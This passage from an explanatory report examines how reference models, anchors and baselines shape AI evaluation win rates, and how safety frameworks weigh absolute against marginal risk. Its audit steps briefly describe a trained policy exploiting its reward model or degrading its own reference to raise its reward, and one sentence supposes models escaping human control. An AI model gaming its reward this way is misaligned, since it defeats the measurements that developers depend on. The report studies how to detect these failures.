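| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% share with any of these anchors, but too few to detect a 55% share even with the best one. With the average anchor, a test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts to detect a 55% share, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Adding prompts doesn't make up for a bad anchor. With about 600 prompts, the ranking from the average anchor agreed with the human ranking nearly as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but the ranking from o3 still agreed much less.

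The evidence is weaker for agreement with people than for agreement with the all-pairs ranking. Rankings based on several anchors, including Qwen3 32B, matched the human ranking better than the all-pairs ranking did (0.495), even though all pairs contain more information. With only 22 models, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The choice of anchor still seems to matter about as much as the choice of judge. Correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514 across judges that compared all pairs, and from 0.324 to 0.581 across anchors used with a single judge.

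Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an external anchor unless the developer needs to rank four or more models. To test a new training method, they recommend comparing it directly with the existing one. With three models, comparing all pairs takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside anchor. For larger rankings, they recommend choosing an anchor from the middle of a similar leaderboard and checking it on a small sample first. In their data, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. Because the middle depends on which models are ranked, the anchor has to change as models improve. Win rates against the old and new anchors can't then be compared unless the developer tests some models against both.

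### When the judge's preferences don't fit one scale

Ranking models against one anchor also assumes that a model which does better against the anchor would do better against every other model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption with the AlpacaEval prompts. They looked at three models at a time and counted the prompts on which the judge's verdicts contradicted each other, for instance when it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

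GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar, which is when evaluators most need help. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of which models it compared. The contradictions came partly from a preference for answers in one position, which also affects weaker judges more. Both judges are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

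Xu and colleagues found no circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders and the results were combined over all prompts. The rankings still changed with the anchor, the model that the others were compared against, because win rates can be inconsistent in size without forming a circle. For example, if A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time each, and A beats C 55% of the time, then A wins both of its comparisons. But with C as the anchor, B scores 60% and A scores 55%, so B ranks above A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two win rates would imply that A beats C 69% of the time, and A would correctly rank first.

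Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results reduces the influence of any one opponent. In Xu and colleagues' test, this raised Kendall's correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863. To reduce the number of comparisons, they also propose placing a new model by a kind of binary search, in which each result determines the next opponent. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the search takes 5 pairings instead of 19 and gives nearly the same ranking.

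### What an arena rating depends on

Chatbot Arena has no fixed anchor. People compare answers from two models and vote, and the site combines the votes into one rating per model. Its developers fit a Bradley–Terry model because the traditional Elo calculation depends too much on the order in which the contests take place. The ratings still use the Elo scale, on which the predicted win rate is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400)).

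A lead of 20 points means an expected win rate of 53%. Like reward scores fitted to comparisons, the ratings have no natural zero, so a high rating doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate or safe.

If all votes fitted a single scale of quality, the pool of opponents would affect only the noise in the ratings, because the Bradley–Terry model corrects for each opponent's strength. Otherwise, the pool can change the ranking, just as adding a third answer reversed the reward scores of the first two in the earlier voting example. If model B beats model C by a much wider margin than model A does, adding more models like C can lift B above A even though most voters prefer A to B. A company that enters several similar models can therefore shift its competitors' ratings.

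The voters matter in the same way. If programmers prefer A to B 70% of the time and everyone else does so 35% of the time, A wins 56% of the votes when programmers cast 60% of them. If the programmers' share falls to 30%, A wins only 45.5%, and its rating drops below B's even though neither model has changed. Voters also ask their own questions, so a change in who visits the site changes both the questions and the people judging the answers. A developer whose users are nurses or lawyers has no reason to expect an overall arena ranking to match those users' preferences.

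A single rating also can't have an error bar that is right for every comparison. Wang gives the example of two nearly identical models and a third that is very different. A paired test between the two similar models has little noise, while a test of either against the third has much more. The arena combines the results of all these contests into one rating per model. For a decision between two models, the relevant evidence is the votes from their direct contests, if there are enough of them.

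### Win rates against human professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses people's work as the reference. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as preparing spreadsheets, legal documents and slide decks, along with a finished piece of work for each. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Some experts could probably identify the model's work, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

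In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rise from 47.6% is far too large to be noise, but the differences at the top are much less certain. By Wang's rule of thumb, 220 tasks with one comparison each would give a standard error of 2.4 points, although repeated samples and graders would reduce it. The "Pro" versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI sells as more capable, scored slightly lower than the standard versions.

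An 84.9% score means that experts considered the model's work at least as good as one professional's in that share of comparisons. It does not mean that the model can do 84.9% of the job, because the tasks come with full instructions and require no conversation with colleagues or clients. Ties also count in the model's favour, so two equally good workers who tied in 10% of comparisons would each score 55%, not 50%. Disagreement between graders adds noise, since two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

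The score doesn't measure how bad each loss is, so a badly formatted table and a wrong tax calculation each count as one loss. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while other models lost most often by failing to follow instructions. An employer who plans to use the work without checking it needs to know how often it contains a serious error, which requires an absolute judgment of each piece of work.

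A fixed human reference also becomes less useful as models improve. If wins and ties followed the Bradley–Terry curve, the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% would be a gain of 1.8 points on the underlying scale, and another gain of the same size would lift the score only to about 97%. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the benchmark has no upper limit, because they can replace the professionals' work with that of stronger models. This would make further gains easier to see, but it would change what the win rate measures. A 70% win rate against an older model shows progress since that model. It shows how the new model compares with professionals only if that can be inferred from the old model's record against them. If the old model beat professionals 85% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 93% for the new one, but such a prediction should be tested because Xu and colleagues measured inconsistent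 win rates. The evaluator could use both references side by side for a while.

The human baseline can also become outdated, because the stored work is what professionals produced when the benchmark was made. If professionals now do the same tasks better with AI tools, a model that beats the stored work may not match a current professional. Collecting new human work would correct this, but it could lower a model's score even though the model had not changed.

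GDPval remains in use, though less prominently. In October 2026, EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) used the benchmark to study how businesses adopt new models. The more GPT-5.6 had improved on a department's kind of tasks in GDPval, the faster that department tended to increase its use of frontier models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 15% of the time.

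Other researchers convert the win rate into money. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits an AI system with a task's full dollar value if its work beats or ties the professional's, and with nothing if it loses. The judge is a small Gemini model, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). Experts agree with each other about as often, but with so few comparisons the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. The all-or-nothing rule also treats a relative verdict as an absolute one. A system gets the full amount for narrowly beating poor work, but nothing for usable work that falls just short of excellent work.

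## Checking whether the reference has changed the measurement

A win rate can rise because the model has improved, because the judge has changed, or because the reference has become easier to beat. The win rate alone doesn't show which of these happened, but a developer can find out with a few inexpensive checks.

### An audit in six steps

1. **Freeze and version the reference.** Store the reference answers themselves, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Record the judge's version, instructions and sampling settings too. Before each new evaluation, have the judge repeat its verdicts on 200 old pairs. If the win rate on those pairs moves by more than it does between two runs on the same day, the judge has changed.

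2. **Swap the reference.** Compare two candidate models with a second reference of similar quality, on the same prompts. Suppose A wins 58% and B 52% against the first reference, but A wins 51% and B 57% against the second. A's lead has gone from +6 points to −6. If the change exceeds about two standard errors, the ranking depends on the particular strengths and weaknesses of the reference.

3. **Damage both answers.** Insert the same serious error, such as the same wrong dose, into both answers of 100 good pairs. The verdicts should hardly change, because the error cancels. If no other score falls either, nothing in the evaluation measures absolute quality. As a control, damage only one answer in each pair. If the damaged answer doesn't lose more often, the judge can't detect the error at all.

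4. **Score a fixed set of answers throughout training.** Have experts rate about 60 answers, from dangerous to excellent, and keep these answers out of the training data. If the judge's or reward model's scores for them drift between checkpoints, the scoring has changed. A frozen reward model always gives them the same scores, so the experts should also rate some fresh answers from each checkpoint. If the reward model scores the fresh answers as highly as the excellent ones but the experts find them mediocre, the policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

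5. **Track the share of "both bad" verdicts.** A share that rises along with the win rate is a warning that the policy is beating worse answers. Mix in a few pairs that are known to be bad, because a judge that never uses the option will always report a share of zero.

6. **Test whether the policy can gain by making its reference worse.** This is possible if the reference is a copy of the policy, works with the same files, or belongs to the same group of responses. When the reward is a difference between two scores, its rise equals the rise in the policy's score minus the rise in the reference's score. If the policy's score rose by 0.2 and the reference's fell by 0.8, four fifths of the gain came from the reference. To find out whether the policy caused the fall, repeat part of the training with a reference that the policy can't affect.

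Freezing the reward used in training can also cause problems. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models for writing and role-play and found that scores from a fixed scorer bunched together as training went on, as also happened in the ArenaRL experiments. Their method therefore reviews the reward system every five training steps. Before adopting a change, it applies the old and new versions to the same stored responses and checks that the new one corrects the fault without disturbing rewards that were already sound. A developer can revise the training reward this way and still measure progress with a separate, frozen test.

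### A rising win rate and falling quality

Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot every month on the same 200 questions. The reference is another company's hosted model, which writes fresh answers each time. Every answer is either sound or contains a serious error. The judge picks the sound answer if there is only one, and otherwise chooses at random. Write p for the chatbot's share of sound answers and r for the hosted model's. If their errors are independent, the chatbot's win rate is

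p(1 − r) + ½ × [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)] = ½ + (p − r) ÷ 2.

Over three months, training makes the chatbot more fluent but less accurate. Meanwhile, the hosting company twice replaces its model with a cheaper one under the same name.

| Month | Chatbot's sound answers | Hosted model's sound answers | Win rate against fresh answers | Win rate against stored answers from month 1 | Pairs with both answers bad |
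|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 2 of 200 |
| 2 | 85% | 70% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 9 of 200 |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 65% | 45% | 20 of 200 |

The win rate rises by 15 points, about three standard errors, while the chatbot's rate of serious errors doubles.

Freezing the reference reverses the trend, but with 200 questions a win rate of 45% is only 1.4 standard errors below 50%. It would be 3.2 below with 1,000 questions. The clearest warning is the rise in the "both bad" count from 2 to 20, but this doesn't show which model got worse. If the chatbot had stayed at 90%, the hosted model's decline alone would have raised the count to 10. Experts can settle the question by marking each of the chatbot's answers as sound or not. The number of sound answers falls from 180 to 160, a drop of 2.8 standard errors.

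Some of the other checks don't show the decline. The judge hasn't changed, so its verdicts on old pairs and its scores for the fixed set stay the same. Swapping the reference helps only if the new one is as good as the hosted model was in month 1. A reference as weak as the current hosted model would again give 65%. If the judge couldn't recognise serious errors, the "both bad" count wouldn't show the decline either, and only the experts' marks would.

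### Adding an absolute level to comparisons

If the audit shows that nothing measures absolute quality, the developer can add such a measure and still use comparisons, for example by setting an absolute pass mark and ranking only the responses that meet it. Li and colleagues describe a version in which a checklist covers the necessary requirements and a finer score separates the responses that pass.

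When a developer averages all the criteria, a response's strengths can compensate for a serious fault. A pass mark prevents this. In an example from Li and colleagues, a response containing unsupported statistics can keep a high score even after the developer adds a criterion about evidence. A separate penalty for the fault is more effective than the added criterion.

A strict pass mark gives the model little to learn from early in training. If 2% of responses pass, 85% of groups of eight contain no passing response. The developer can also rank the failures, as long as every failure gets a lower reward than every pass, and record the pass rate separately.

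The evidence for this design is indirect. Li and colleagues' method improved on the starting model by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play, but it could change the criteria, the scoring and the way scores were combined, so the gains don't show what a pass mark contributes by itself.

A few absolute labels can instead set the zero point of a comparison-based score. The evidence here is more direct, because *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results with and without such labels. Adding the labels lowered scores on RewardBench but raised the average on three other benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points at all four model sizes. So adding absolute information doesn't have to make a reward model much worse at ranking. These benchmarks don't test whether a release threshold set on the scores would work.

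A judge can also use a rubric to compare two responses. Li and colleagues compared their method with OpenRS, which builds its criteria from the differences between responses. With the same training data, algorithm and judge model, OpenRS produced lower final quality on both tasks. This is only weak evidence against pairwise rubrics, because Li and colleagues' method also revised its rewards during training.

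In the translation trials described earlier, annotators gave the weakest system higher absolute scores when they saw its translations beside those of other systems. A developer who uses a pass mark should therefore show the judge each response on its own.

### Decisions that need an absolute standard

A rule that uses only the differences between candidates can pick the best one, but it can't reject all of them for being unsafe.

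Release thresholds therefore need an absolute standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that, with suitable tools, the model could find new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on many hardened targets without step-by-step human direction. This finding would require stronger safeguards even if every earlier model had been just as capable.

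A developer also needs an absolute standard to refuse every candidate, because a ranking would still put one of them first. For example, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The decision to stop training can be relative or absolute. If new checkpoints no longer beat old ones, a comparison is enough to show that further training brings no improvement. But a model can become dangerous while its win rate is still rising. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 after finding that Astra might have reached the cybersecurity threshold.

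### A controlled trial of AI help in biology

Some absolute risks are hard to measure directly. To find out whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous biological work, researchers run trials in which one group has AI and a control group does not. The result is the difference between the two groups, so it depends on what the control group can use.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies'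 safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one in cell culture came close (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

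The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The control group could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post questions. The trial therefore measures what AI added to those resources, of which both groups named YouTube the most helpful. If the control group had used only printed books, its completion rates would probably have been lower and the same AI models would have appeared more useful.

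The researchers also blocked the AI summaries that search engines display. Otherwise, the control group would have had some AI help, which could have narrowed the difference between the groups even though the models were just as capable. When AI is part of every common tool, a comparison with "the internet" will no longer measure the effect of AI as a whole.

The completion rates matter as much as the difference between them. If half of each group had completed the core tasks, the trial would still have shown no advantage for AI, but it would also have shown that novices with internet access were far more capable than anyone expected. The 5.2% rate is not the probability that a novice could make a dangerous virus, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to join the steps into a complete project. They warn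 against using the results as a worst-case estimate, and the models date from 2025.

### Risk measured against competitors

AI companies face the same choice of baseline when they decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) distinguish *absolute risk*, the total amount of risk, from *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from some baseline. They found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

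OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, begins with an absolute requirement. A model with "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. The framework then allows an exception if another developer creates a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't use comparable safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if

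- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

This wording may soon change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

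Anthropic has changed the central commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 (2025) described a pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", although it allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Version 3.4 (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise to meet those recommendations.

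The newer policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If marginal risk plays a major role in that justification, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

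For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it must first make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must match or exceed them. Neither promise applies when a competitor has a comparable model with weak safeguards, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

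The main argument for relative clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little by itself. If a malicious user can get the same help elsewhere, additional safeguards have drawbacks but don't prevent much harm. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than absolute risk.

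The argument works only if a company can judge its competitors correctly. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess their own models, know less about other companies' models, and have a commercial reason to underestimate competitors' safeguards. Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model can add risk. It may reach people who didn't know about the first, and harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. A malicious user may also combine the strengths of both models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

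Under some definitions of marginal risk, an assessment can miss a danger that several models share. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's 2025 framework, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could argue that the scenario would occur without its own, and neither model would count as critical. They compare this to a worker who develops a fatal disease after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of the operators liable.

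In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi similarly writes that "Reality does not grade on a curve," objecting to the excuse that a company's competitors follow the same practices.

A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. Suppose every release raises total risk by 5% over its current level, and each company considers 5% acceptable. After 20 releases, total risk is 2.7 times its original level, although no single decision exceeded the limit. Freezing the baseline exposes the increase, just as storing the hosted model's answers did in the chatbot example. Anthropic's current policy suggests a fixed baseline for one threshold, which concerns whether a model replaces scarce expertise in developing new biological or chemical weapons. The model is compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by competitors don't change the reference.
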